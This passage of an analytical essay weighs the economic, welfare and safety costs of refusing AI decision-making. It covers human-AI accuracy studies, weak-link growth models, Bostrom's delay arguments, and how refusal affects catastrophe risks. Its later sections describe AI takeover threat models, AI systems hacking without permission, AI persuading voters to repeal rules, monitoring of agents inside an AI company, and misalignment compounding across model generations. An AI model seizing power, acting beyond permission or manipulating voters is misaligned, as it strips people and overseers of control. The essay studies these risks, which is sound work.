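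*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments that measured how well people, AI systems and the two together did the same task. In more than 95 per cent of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely individual results vary. But they did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23.

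The outcome depended mostly on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either. When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own. Vaccaro and her co-authors illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
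| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% correct | 69% correct |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% correct | 73% correct | 90% correct |

In a million hotel reviews, the AI alone would make 270,000 mistakes. A rule that gave people the final say would lead to 40,000 more mistakes than that, or 180,000 more if it also hid the AI's answer from them. For birds, giving people the final say would prevent 170,000 mistakes. Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

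The same researchers repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). They used AI agents to find and read the studies, and collected 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, this time by 0.53 standard deviations, but 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second result rests on only 171 of the comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. The researchers also checked the agents' work on samples of only 30 papers at each stage. Still, the two reviews share almost no studies, so their agreement is good evidence that the pattern isn't limited to older systems.

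Both reviews slightly understate the accuracy of people and AI working together, because they compare the combination with the higher of two measured scores, which luck tends to inflate. They also cover only the tasks researchers chose to study, so a benefits agency would have to test its own. But they suggest that as AI becomes better than people at more tasks, giving a person the final say will lower accuracy more often.

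Dividing the work differently may reduce this loss. In the newer review, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled separate parts of a task. This is only a correlation, and the 2024 review found just three experiments that had assigned the parts in advance. The benefits agency could apply the idea by letting software add up a claimant's savings and leaving officials to judge whether a couple who share a flat are really living together.

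Wages are easier to estimate. If officials spend 12 minutes on each claim, a million claims a year take 200,000 hours. At an assumed $40 an hour, including overheads, that costs $8 million a year, or $8 a claim. If the officials prevent 30,000 mistakes, the agency pays about $267 for each mistake prevented. Wrongly refusing someone a month's rent does more harm than that, so the review would be worth paying for. If the software is more accurate and the officials add 30,000 mistakes instead, the agency pays the same $8 million for worse decisions.

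An agency that hires too few officials spends less on wages but makes claimants wait. If a million people each wait six weeks longer than they would if software decided their claims, the extra waiting totals about 115,000 years. An estimate shouldn't include both this delay and the wages of a full staff, because a full staff would clear claims as they came in.

### How reserved tasks can hold back an economy

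Adding up the losses from individual decisions understates the total when other work has to wait for those decisions. A factory that AI designs in a day produces nothing until an official approves it a year later. Economists call a slow but necessary task like this approval a weak link. Jones points out in *AI and Our Economic Future* that desktop computers have 100 million times more transistors than they did in the 1970s, but people are not 100 million times more productive.

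Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, built this idea into a model of automation. They started from William Baumol's 1967 observation that industries which improve quickly often shrink as a share of the economy, while those that improve slowly grow. In their model, machines do some of the economy's many tasks and people do the rest, and total output depends heavily on whichever tasks lag behind.

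The cost of refusing AI decisions depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At an elasticity of 0.5, when a task becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to another, its relative use falls by only about half a per cent, because people can't easily do without it.

Suppose that the elasticity is 0.5 and that all tasks have equal weight. Let x be the amount of a task that gets done, with x equal to 1 for every task at the start. The model's formula then reduces to:

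Output = 1 ÷ (the average of 1/x across all tasks)

At the start, output is 1. Now suppose the law reserves a fifth of tasks for people, and AI does an unlimited amount of everything else. For the automated tasks, 1/x falls to zero. If workers stay put, as many people do the reserved tasks as before, so x is still 1 there:

Output = 1 ÷ (0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1) = 5

The economy can therefore never produce more than five times what it produced at the start, however good AI becomes. But AI has also taken over the work of four-fifths of the workforce. If all those people move into the reserved tasks, each of these tasks has five times as many workers, and x rises to 5:

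Output = 1 ÷ (0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1/5) = 25

Real AI would do more of each task, but not an unlimited amount. The table shows total output in these less extreme cases, as a multiple of the starting level.

| AI does this much more of each automated task | No tasks reserved | A fifth reserved, workers stay put | A fifth reserved, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10 | 3.6 | 8.3 |
| 100 times | 100 | 4.8 | 20.8 |
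| Unlimited | Unlimited | 5 | 25 |

If workers can move, the rule costs 17 per cent of output when AI does ten times as much of each task, and 79 per cent when it does a hundred times as much. Even in the second case, people in the refusing country become about 21 times richer than they were, so they may not feel any loss unless they compare themselves with their neighbours.

A narrower rule would restrict output far less. Reserving 1 per cent of tasks instead of a fifth would raise the limits from 5 and 25 to 100 and 10,000. If a fifth of tasks were still reserved but advice from AI let people do them twice as fast, the limits would double to 10 and 50. Decisions about parole, benefits and dismissals probably make up a very small share of all work, so reserving them would have little effect on output unless a great deal of other work had to wait for them.

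The results depend heavily on the elasticity. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post, reports that Jones uses a figure of 0.2, which would make the limits about 1.5 and 7.5. With an elasticity of 1 or more, there would be no limit, because people could make up for the scarce tasks by using more of the plentiful ones. Nobody knows the right figure for an economy full of capable AI, and it could differ between reserved tasks. For example, a country could do without some human tax advisers more easily than without judges.

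The blogger thinks weak links will hold back growth much less than Jones expects, probably because the two disagree about how general-purpose AI will be. This objection is reasonable for tasks that are merely difficult for AI, since a more general system might learn to do them. It doesn't apply to tasks that the law reserves for humans, because the rule creates a weak link however capable the AI is.

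For the same reason, a refusal costs nothing where AI couldn't have done the work anyway. If AI can't do a fifth of tasks, reserving exactly those tasks for people changes nothing, but reserving a different fifth leaves people with two-fifths of all tasks and lowers the limits from 5 and 25 to 2.5 and about 6. People who expect AI to remain bad at many things should therefore expect refusal to cost little, provided the rule covers those things.

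Growth forecasts disagree so much that the price of a broad refusal could be trivial or enormous. Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) presents a growth model, based on the history of automation, in which weak links slow growth. In this model, acceleration raises output by only 4 per cent by 2040 and 19 per cent by 2060. If the model is right, a country that missed the whole acceleration would be about 4 per cent poorer in 2040.

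In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) consider it plausible that AI able to replace most human labour would make economies grow about ten times faster. An economy growing by 2 per cent a year is 22 per cent bigger after a decade, whereas one growing by 20 per cent is six times its original size. The authors conclude that none of the nine objections they examine, including regulation, decisively rules out such growth. But they think it would be wrong to be confident that it will happen, partly because nobody knows how strictly governments will regulate AI. Their later essay with Barnett was less cautious and called full automation inevitable.

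### A company where review fell behind

Code review at a software company is a real example of a weak link. A colleague normally reads each change a programmer proposes before it goes into the company's software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double their output, measured in completed changes, within a year.

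The average developer's output rose from 21.2 changes a month to 44.3, so human review didn't prevent a large gain. But the company produced 3.1 times as many changes with only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had to handle about twice as many. By the end, AI had written about 90 per cent of the changes. AI-written changes took about 20 per cent longer to get from the first human review to approval than other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month. He and colleagues warn that the AI-written changes may have been more complicated in ways they couldn't measure.

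The company kept up by having people review less. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Automated reviewers took over much of the work. Officials at an understaffed benefits agency would similarly drift from reviewing decisions to just signing them. At this company, the shift took less than a year.

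We can use these figures to estimate roughly how much output the company would have lost under a strict rule. By the end, people were reviewing about 2.4 times as many changes as before. If the company had required review of 89 per cent of changes, and its reviewers could have handled no more than they did, total output would have risen to 2.4 times its old level instead of 3.1 times. If it had required written comments on 39 per cent, output would have risen to only about 1.7 times its old level. A strict rule would thus have reduced the company's final output by about a quarter to nearly half, though the company could have recovered some of that by training more reviewers.

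It's unclear what the company lost by reviewing less. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes than before, which suggests that quality didn't suddenly collapse. But this measure misses security holes and code that becomes hard to maintain years later. The study by He and colleagues also covers an unusually favourable case, since the company was enthusiastic about AI and put no limit on spending. In nine months, its monthly bill for one AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer. An estimate of the cost of refusing AI should subtract what an organisation saves by not paying such bills.

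### Whether refusal slows technological progress

A society can refuse AI decisions in public life and still let AI do research. Even if officials decide every benefit claim and judges decide every parole case, chemists can still ask AI which molecule to test next. The refusal would slow research only indirectly, by leaving less money for it or by delaying inventions that need official approval before use. New medicines are the clearest example, because patients can't benefit from a drug until regulators have read the evidence.

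Refusing AI decisions in research would slow progress directly. Aghion and his co-authors apply their model to the production of ideas as well as goods, and find that weak links in producing ideas can prevent explosive growth. If a law required people to choose every experiment and judge every result, laboratories would soon have far more AI-generated hypotheses than scientists could consider. On the same assumptions as before, reserving a fifth of research tasks would limit research to 5 or 25 times its starting level.

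Proposals to limit research by AI mostly concern research on AI itself, like Anthropic's 14-day wait before a new model helps build the next one. Such a rule leaves existing models free to work on malaria or batteries, but it could delay cures that only a much more capable model would find. Several philosophers and economists have tried to work out how much such delays matter.

### The cost of delay and the cost of stagnation

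Bostrom (2003) argued in *Astronomical Waste* that slow technological progress causes an enormous hidden loss. If humanity eventually settles other star systems, it could support vast numbers of happy people, and every moment of delay means that some of them never live. His lowest estimate, which assumes ten billion biological humans per star, is that each second of delay in settling the surrounding supercluster of galaxies loses more than ten trillion possible lives.

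Bostrom concluded from this that safety matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years. If people could use them for one billion, a delay of ten million years would waste 1 per cent of that time. Cutting the risk of losing the whole future by one percentage point would save just as much. So for a utilitarian who counts future lives equally with present ones, almost any delay is worth accepting if it makes survival even slightly more likely.

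The argument applies to temporary delays. Bostrom would count a refusal that stopped progress forever as an existential catastrophe, even if people were safe and comfortable, because it would permanently curtail humanity's potential.

Slow progress is very different from none. An economy that grows by 2 per cent a year becomes a hundred times richer in about 233 years, and one that grows by 1 per cent does so in about 463. The extra 230 years hardly matter on Bostrom's scale, though they would matter a great deal to the people who lived during them. Likewise, the limits in the task model amount to stagnation only if people never get better at the reserved tasks. If training and better tools made people 1 per cent more productive at those tasks each year, the limits would double about every 70 years.

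A temporary refusal can also become permanent by accident. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists this among the ways a pause in AI development could go wrong. Governments might introduce a short pause to let safety research catch up, then extend it repeatedly. Bostrom also worries that a pause might move the work to less careful countries or to the military, or require so much surveillance that governments became more totalitarian. But a refusal of AI decisions would be easy to reverse, and an expiry date would make each generation of voters choose again.

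In the 2026 paper Bostrom considers only people who are alive today, and for them the losses from waiting are much greater. About 170,000 people die every day. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence, if it went well, would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. That rate is about 0.07 per cent a year, so people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If superintelligence had a probability p of killing everyone at once and otherwise went well, launching it would lengthen the average life as long as (1 − p) × 1,400 was more than 40, which is true for any p below about 97 per cent.

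That figure assumes extraordinary medical success. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the same calculation would allow a risk of at most 33 per cent. The calculation also treats a life of 1,400 years as exactly 35 times as good as one of 40, although few people would risk their lives on that basis. When Bostrom accounts for this reluctance and for safety research that lowers the risk over time, waiting becomes more attractive, but the best delay is usually still a matter of years. He often finds it best to develop the technology quickly, then pause for months or a few years before using it widely, because researchers could learn most from the finished system.

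Bostrom's two papers reach such different conclusions mainly because the first counts people who don't exist yet. To someone who cares about those future people, a 97 per cent chance of extinction is unthinkable. In a note added to an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he had planned to analyse the question from that point of view too, and that anyone judging the best timing overall must consider factors he left out. Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, calls the paper's position abhorrent in present circumstances. At 58, he is old enough to gain from faster medical progress, but he fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

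The paper is also easy to misapply. It estimates the harm from delaying superintelligence, and a country that keeps human parole boards doesn't delay superintelligence. Bostrom's reasoning also suggests how to make a longer wait less dangerous. Suppose that medicine was about to cut the rate of age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years, without superintelligence. People could then wait 50 years at about the risk of death they now face in less than ten. A society that restricted the most powerful AI but gave medical researchers every other kind could therefore wait longer without raising the risk of death as much.

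Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, uses an economic model to address the same question, weighing faster growth against the risk of extinction. As Bostrom summarises the model, a planner who cares about total welfare decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a fixed chance each year of killing everyone. The answer depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra wealth falls as people get richer. If people who already have plenty would gain little from having ten times more, they shouldn't risk their lives for it. But if AI also lowers death rates, the planner accepts much more risk, because longer life remains valuable to people who are already rich.

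Small changes to such models can change which policy looks best. Houlden extended Jones's analysis to include growth without AI and safety research during a pause. A correction to the resulting post, *The AI Dilemma*, reports that a coding error had hidden some cases in which a temporary pause was best. The models are useful for showing which assumptions matter, but nobody should use them to choose a date.

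### What a society gains by refusing

Refusal has benefits besides any reduction in the risk of catastrophe, and an estimate should subtract them from the cost. Few researchers have measured these benefits, so the figures that follow are only illustrations.

The most obvious gain from refusal is that people can contest a decision before someone who can change it. Britain already provides this while letting software decide, so an estimate should count only what refusal adds. Suppose software wrongly decides 20,000 claims a year. If one in ten of the people affected appeals and officials correct every mistake they see, 18,000 wrong decisions remain. Having officials decide at the start would protect people who never appeal, but only if the officials made fewer than 18,000 mistakes.

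Many people might want a human decision even if it were no more accurate than an AI's, because an official can hear them out and has to answer for the result. The parking permit trial proposed earlier could show the agency roughly how much people value this, if the researchers varied how long they had to wait for an official. For example, most people might wait an extra week but not an extra month.

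Officials who keep making decisions also stay skilled at making them. Vaccaro and her co-authors acknowledge that the experiments they reviewed can't measure this benefit, because the experiments don't follow people over the long term. Like insurance, maintaining this skill costs the agency money every year but helps only if the software fails or has to be withdrawn. To spend less, the agency could have people decide only a random tenth of the million claims, which would cost about $800,000 a year at $8 a claim and keep a small team in practice. That team could train others in an emergency but couldn't take over all the work.

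Finally, refusal can prevent large-scale failures. One tired official makes mistakes in a few hundred cases, but a faulty software update can affect every case in the country. Suppose software normally gets 2 per cent of a million claims wrong, or 20,000, but 40 per cent, or 400,000, in a year with a bad update that nobody notices. If bad years came more often than about once in 13, officials with a steady error rate of 5 per cent would make fewer mistakes on average.

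An average error rate from a short trial would probably miss this danger, because the trial would probably fall in a good year. Human decisions carry the same danger, since a badly worded instruction can lead thousands of officials to make the same mistake, though some of them may notice and object. Careful testing of updates would make bad years rarer and would cost less than refusing AI altogether.

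### Who pays

The people who would benefit from a refusal are often not the people who would bear its costs. The table shows who bears each cost and how a government could reduce it or pass it to someone else.

| Cost | Who bears it | How to reduce or shift it |
|---|---|---|
| Officials' wages | Taxpayers, or a private firm's customers and owners | Review only the claims where mistakes do most harm |
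| Claims wrongly refused | Claimants | Let software approve claims but not refuse them |
| Claims wrongly approved | Taxpayers | Have officials check large payments |
| Waiting | Claimants, especially those without savings | Pay people provisionally while they wait |
| Lower output | Consumers and owners of AI companies | Reserve fewer tasks and allow advice |
| Slower medical research | People who are ill or old | Leave medical research out of the rule |

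Workers in the reserved jobs would gain, and in the task model they might gain a great deal. Suppose again that the law reserves a fifth of tasks and AI does a hundred times as much of the others. The automated goods become very cheap, so people spend most of their income on the scarce human work. If everyone can move into the reserved jobs, workers as a whole earn about 83 per cent of all income. If nobody can move, the fifth of workers who already have those jobs earn about 96 per cent, and the rest have no work.

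The real numbers would be less extreme, but the danger is plausible. A rule that only lawyers may draw up contracts, for example, would enrich lawyers at the expense of everyone who needs a contract. Professional bodies would have good reason to defend the rule and keep newcomers out, even if the rule no longer protected anyone. A government that wanted the benefits of refusal to spread would have to make it easy to train for the reserved jobs.

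The harm from slower medical progress is the hardest to share fairly. Bostrom notes that people who are old, sick or poor should prefer superintelligence sooner than people who are healthy and comfortable, because they have less to lose and can't wait as long. A healthy 30-year-old voter might sensibly support a ten-year delay for safety, but a patient with a fatal illness would probably die before it ended. Taxpayers can't compensate that patient the way they can compensate a claimant for six weeks without rent. This is a strong reason to exempt medical research from any refusal that doesn't need to include it.

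## How refusal changes the arguments about catastrophe

Refusing to let AI make decisions could use more public money, delay people's claims and lead to some patients' deaths, so voters need some idea of how much danger it would remove. A refusal that worked in public institutions and ordinary firms would greatly weaken the arguments that catastrophe will come from people giving up control one useful step at a time. It would do little about AI companies that use their own models to build better ones, or about a system that takes power without anyone's consent. It could make those dangers worse if it helped less careful developers get ahead.

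### What refusal removes from each premise

The arguments from voluntary delegation assume that people will hand over decisions, whether willingly, under pressure from rivals or without noticing, and that they won't be able to take them back.

A human-only rule stops managers from delegating decisions to AI, even if they still want to. The head of a benefits agency may prefer software to officials, but she can't let it decide claims until legislators repeal the rule. Delegation then depends on what voters want, and most Americans say they don't want it.

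Voters might change their minds, and AI could help persuade them. A company that sold benefits software could have an AI system argue for repeal with individual voters, though supporters of the rule could use AI too. If voters consented only because an AI system had out-argued them, their consent would be poor evidence that they wanted to delegate. Requiring a public vote before repeal, as Kansas did with its data centre ban, protects a rule from lobbyists but not from this kind of persuasion.

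A rule that binds every competitor removes the pressure to delegate, but that may not be enough to preserve people's influence. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states serve people largely because they need human work, so it also matters how much work the rule reserves for people. The table uses the same task model as the earlier estimate of lost output. It assumes that AI does a hundred times as much of every automated task and that everyone moves into the jobs that the law reserves.

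| Tasks reserved for people | Output lost | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 1% |
| 5% | 17% | 21% |
| 10% | 47% | 53% |
| 20% | 79% | 83% |

In this model, a refusal that does not reduce output preserves almost none of workers' bargaining power. To keep workers' share of output at its current 60 per cent, the United States would have to reserve more than a tenth of all tasks for people and give up over half of what it could have produced, although it would still be far richer than it is today.

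Keeping AI out of a few jobs can protect more human influence than the number of jobs suggests, if they are the right ones. A government that relies on human soldiers and police has to keep them willing to obey, even if they do a tiny share of the country's work. Reserving tax advice for people would not give them comparable influence over the government.

Refusal also makes delegation easier to notice. Without a rule, an agency can let software take over gradually and unannounced, but a rule means that the agency breaks the law at some point, and an auditor can find out by planting errors or rechecking claims. Even with a rule, officials who may lawfully take advice from AI can come to depend on it. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest a broader test. They say people can keep meaningful influence without supervising every action, but only if they can in practice shape important goals, challenge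 decisions and change the arrangements under which AI works. A country could check this by counting how many appeals succeed, or by looking at when its legislature last changed a rule that the software applies.

Refusal does most to weaken the premise that people can't take decisions back from AI. Sienicki and Sienicki count delegation as permanent disempowerment only if no realistic way to restore people's influence remains. It isn't enough to show that people have little influence today, or that they failed to recover it by a particular date. Anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment must explain why recovery would stay impossible.

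Under this definition, an agency could delegate many decisions without contributing to a permanent loss. For example, software might decide most claims while officials decide a random tenth. The agency would keep the records officials need to take over the rest, and the legal power to withdraw the software. Returning to human decisions would be slow and expensive, but possible. Societies can end up delegating because they want to, because they face competition, or because they aren't paying attention, and any one of these can be enough. But every version of the argument requires the loss to be irreversible, so preserving a way back protects against permanent loss better than removing any one reason to delegate. However, the definition excludes a loss of control that lasted two centuries, which would still be a disaster for everyone who lived through it.

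### Delegation inside AI companies

These premises mainly concern public institutions and firms delegating decisions to AI. People could also lose control if AI companies delegated their internal decisions to AI, or if AI systems seized power. Refusal affects these three routes to catastrophe very differently.

Internal deployment is an AI company's use of its own models for its own work, including building the next models. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, this figure is for August, up from below 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used a scale developed by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without a human in the loop. "Leads" means AL4, where AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.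 AI either led or collaborated with people in more than 90 per cent of the work. None of the work Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

Anthropic based the figure on Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that no standard method exists for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky. The exact percentage therefore deserves little trust, but the rise since February is probably real because it is too large to come from small errors in classifying tasks.

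A person who supervises this work may see little of it. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. A monitoring system checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system reviewed the agents' records afterwards and flagged about 100,000 a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reached a person. Researchers can also catch mistakes when they use what the agents produce, but Anthropic already leaves most of the checking to software.

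Faults could pass from one generation of AI models to the next. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic's warning that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as models build their successors, until people lose control. Misalignment here means behavior that a model's developers didn't intend. Researchers who rely on a model to design and test its successor might not notice a fault that both models share. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that securing and monitoring models would become much more important if they could build their successors entirely by themselves.

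Models are also making more of the choices that direct research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment on difficult choices about the next step in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgment 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. Researchers who expect Claude to choose well have less reason to make the choice themselves.

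The safety organisation METR spent about 11 weeks investigating how much AI had accelerated Anthropic's work. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found the company's models improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, again with great uncertainty. It gave little weight to staff guesses that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive, partly because one employee's speed doesn't carry over to the whole company.

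No vote or law described so far restricts this delegation. Article 22 and California's law on dismissals cover only decisions about particular people. An AI system that chooses an experiment isn't deciding anyone's claim, so nobody can appeal. Voters can block a data centre, but METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

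The public also struggles to see how fast AI is advancing. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that outsiders and policymakers can't easily judge the rate of progress, because most research happens inside the leading companies. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with private data and found that the report understated the acceleration. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so METR's readers have a similar problem.

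Legislators could still regulate internal deployment, but they would have to write a separate rule for it, such as the waiting period that Amodei wants before a company uses a new model to build the next one. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Trump rejected new rules after Amodei called for regulation, so American companies may continue to set their own limits for now.

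### How much power AI would have to seize

AI systems can also act without permission, as they did in several hacking incidents in 2026. A law about who may decide benefit claims doesn't remove the abilities that make this possible. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* says that powerful cybersecurity skills emerged as the company's models got better at predicting text, and that nobody could be sure in advance when such skills would appear. A country that forbade every automated decision could still have a laboratory that accidentally trained a dangerous model.

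Hacking skill alone would not enable AI to disempower humanity. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) argues that people would not automatically lose power if AI systems became powerful. For example, a researcher who cures cancer gains wealth and influence while also giving her patients more years of life. An argument that AI will disempower humanity must therefore explain why AI would gain power at people's expense.

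Bales considers two explanations. AI systems might want to control people, either to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. This motive would make sense only if the systems' abilities fell in a middle range, which he calls the Goldilocks zone. A weak system couldn't control people, while an extremely strong one might not benefit from their work or be threatened by them. Force would also have to serve the system better than trade. People would probably use the AI systems they still controlled to fight back, so even a selfish system might prefer to pay them.

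Alternatively, AI systems might ignore people and take resources for their own goals. The danger depends on how broad those goals are. A system that has one minute to advise on a share purchase needs few resources, but one that tries to make as much money as possible, forever, could always use more. If such a system could take nearly everything, people might be unable to feed themselves, even though it was not trying to control them.

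Bales concluded in 2024 that the most radical forms of human disempowerment require extremely strong AI empowerment, and that the arguments for expecting that are speculative. AI systems have become much more capable since then, so it is easier to believe that they will surpass people at the relevant tasks. It's still unclear whether they will have goals of unlimited scope or be able to seize almost everything. Bales regards the question as unsettled, which is a good reason to give this route to catastrophe a lower probability than the people most worried about it do, but not to ignore it.

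One claim Bales lists is that people will voluntarily hand substantial power to AI systems. Refusal could make this claim false. A system that didn't already run payments, power stations or weapons would have to take control of them, which would require it to be more capable. But Bales notes that radical disempowerment doesn't require all his claims to be true. A sufficiently capable system might take control without being given power first.

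### An invented calculation

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a catastrophe without refusal is 10 per cent. Delegation across public institutions and firms accounts for 5 percentage points, delegation inside AI companies for 3 and seizure of power for 2. We can add these risks because we assume that each possible catastrophe belongs to only one route.

The 5 points could come from a 20 per cent chance that people lose control of their institutions, followed by a 25 per cent chance that they can't recover it. Refusal reduces the chance of losing control from 20 to 10 per cent. Some risk remains because exporters still face foreign rivals and some officials still sign whatever the software drafts. Keeping trained staff reduces the chance of failing to recover control from 25 to 20 per cent. Since 20 per cent of 10 per cent is 2 per cent, refusal removes 3 points from this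 route.

The 3 points from delegation inside AI companies don't change, because the rule covers benefits, loans and dismissals but not AI research.

A seizure of power becomes more likely if refusal shifts power to less careful developers. Suppose the risk of a seizure is 1 per cent if a careful developer builds the most capable systems and 5 per cent if a careless one does. If the careless developer has a 25 per cent chance of leading, the average risk is 2 per cent. When a country refuses to let AI make decisions, its companies sell less AI at home and have less to spend on research, so a careless foreign rival is more likely to overtake them. If the rival's chance of leading rises to 37.5 per cent, the average risk rises to 2.5 per cent.

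The total falls from 10 to 7.5 points. The table shows how it changes under different assumptions.

| What happens | Public institutions and firms | Inside AI companies | Seizure of power | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refusal | 5 | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| Refusal works and careless developers gain a little | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Officials sign whatever the software drafts | 4.8 | 3 | 2.5 | 10.3 |
| Refusal works but careless developers probably take the lead | 2 | 4.5 | 4 | 10.5 |
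| All leading countries also restrict AI companies | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 5.5 |

Refusal raises the total risk of catastrophe if it adds more risk through other routes than it removes from delegation across institutions and firms. This can happen if the rule is too weak to remove much risk, or if careless developers gain so much that the added risk exceeds what even a strong rule removes.

The result also depends on how large each risk was before refusal. In the main example, refusal cuts the risk from public institutions and firms by 60 per cent and raises the risk of seizure by 25 per cent. Refusal therefore raises the total risk if seizure starts out more than 2.4 times as likely as a catastrophe through public institutions and firms. Suppose someone puts the risk from public institutions and firms at 1 point, the risk that refusal leaves unchanged at 3, and the risk of seizure at 6. Refusal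 would change these to 0.4, 3 and 7.5, raising the total from 10 to 10.9. Two people could therefore agree on how refusal affects each risk but disagree about whether to support it, because their initial estimates differ.

Treating the routes as exclusive simplifies the arithmetic but leaves out how they affect one another. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise divide existential outcomes into branches that don't overlap, but warn that the causes behind them may interact. If AI systems found it harder to seize power in a country that had never given them control of its institutions, refusal might lower the risk of a seizure from 2 points to 1.5 instead of raising it, which would bring the total to 6.5.

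The assumption about careless developers could also be wrong. A country that insists on human decisions might have careful AI companies, since its voters would probably demand caution from them too. But if its companies were the careless ones, shrinking their market would make everyone safer.

### Whether refusal buys time or gives away the lead

Supporters of refusal hope it will give researchers time to make AI safer. Bales describes a feedback loop in which profitable AI attracts money for research, which produces better AI and more profit. If banks and public agencies couldn't buy software to make their decisions, AI companies would have less money to invest. But a ban limited to benefits, parole and dismissals would reduce their sales only slightly, so it would probably give researchers very little time.

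Refusing AI inside the companies would slow development much more. If AI accounts for four-fifths of the acceleration at Anthropic, research there without AI would run at about 1.2 times its earlier pace instead of twice. Work that now takes a year would take about 20 months. This estimate is rough because METR's figures are uncertain and researchers already had some help from AI during the earlier period. The delay seems unlikely to happen on its own, since METR saw no sign of an obstacle that would stop progress over the following 12 months, although it wasn't confident about this.

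Extra time helps only if people use it to improve their control over AI. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a gap between what AI systems can do and people's capacity to understand, monitor and stop them. Refusing all use of AI in research could slow progress on both, because safety researchers use AI too. Mint reports that in one week in July, safety work received about 12 per cent of the computing power Anthropic devoted to AI-driven research. A rule that slowed the building of new models but let safety researchers keep using existing ones would do more to narrow the gap than a complete refusal.

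Refusal can also weaken defences. If an attack by AI takes seconds, a country that waits for an official to approve each response will respond too late. Bales expects people to resist a hostile AI system partly by using other AI systems, so a country that had never learned to use them would be easier to overpower.

People might want to keep some machine decisions, such as those made by Anthropic's monitoring system. If a law had required a person to approve each of the billion decisions the system checked in August, and each approval took ten seconds, Anthropic would have needed about 22,000 people working six hours a day. They would probably have become as careless as the officials who have 43 seconds for each benefit claim.

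A refusal could avoid much of this harm if it let software block an agent, disconnect a computer or freeze a payment, but let only a person lift the block. California has a similar rule in health insurance, where software may approve treatment but only a professional may refuse it. Automated blocks can still do damage, for instance by mistakenly shutting down a hospital's computers, so some would need a quick appeal to a person.

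The most serious objection is that refusal lets others take the lead. According to ETV Bharat, McCandlish defended Anthropic's redactions partly by arguing that revealing what had sped up its research would show others how to go faster. This argument was convenient for Anthropic, which also wanted to protect its commercial secrets. But if he is right that competitors could use the information, Anthropic might soon fall behind one of them by giving up AI in its research. The loss would be greater if that competitor took fewer precautions.

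This objection has little force against human parole boards or benefits offices. They don't build advanced AI, so a country can keep people making those decisions without giving up much of its lead. The objection has much more force against a country that, acting alone, forbids its AI companies to use their own models, or an army that, acting alone, gives up automated defences. The easiest refusals to defend are therefore those that keep it possible to return to human decision-making in public life. Refusals inside AI companies could reduce risks that ordinary rules don't cover, but they need to bind the main rivals as well.

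### Which arguments refusal weakens most

A broad refusal would weaken the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* more than the others. That argument depends on people becoming unnecessary to economies, culture and states, and the refusal would keep them necessary to at least economies and states. Culture is harder to protect. A law can stop software from deciding who gets a loan, but it can't easily stop people from preferring songs, friends or political opinions that come from AI. Voters whose opinions AI had shaped might eventually vote to end the refusal.

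Refusal also considerably weakens the argument for Christiano's slow decline, in which institutions pursue measurable goals at the expense of what people really want. Officials who decide claims themselves can notice when their agency is closing cases quickly but deciding them badly. They can also contribute to the problem, since managers were giving staff bad targets long before AI. Refusal makes such mistakes easier to correct but doesn't prevent them.

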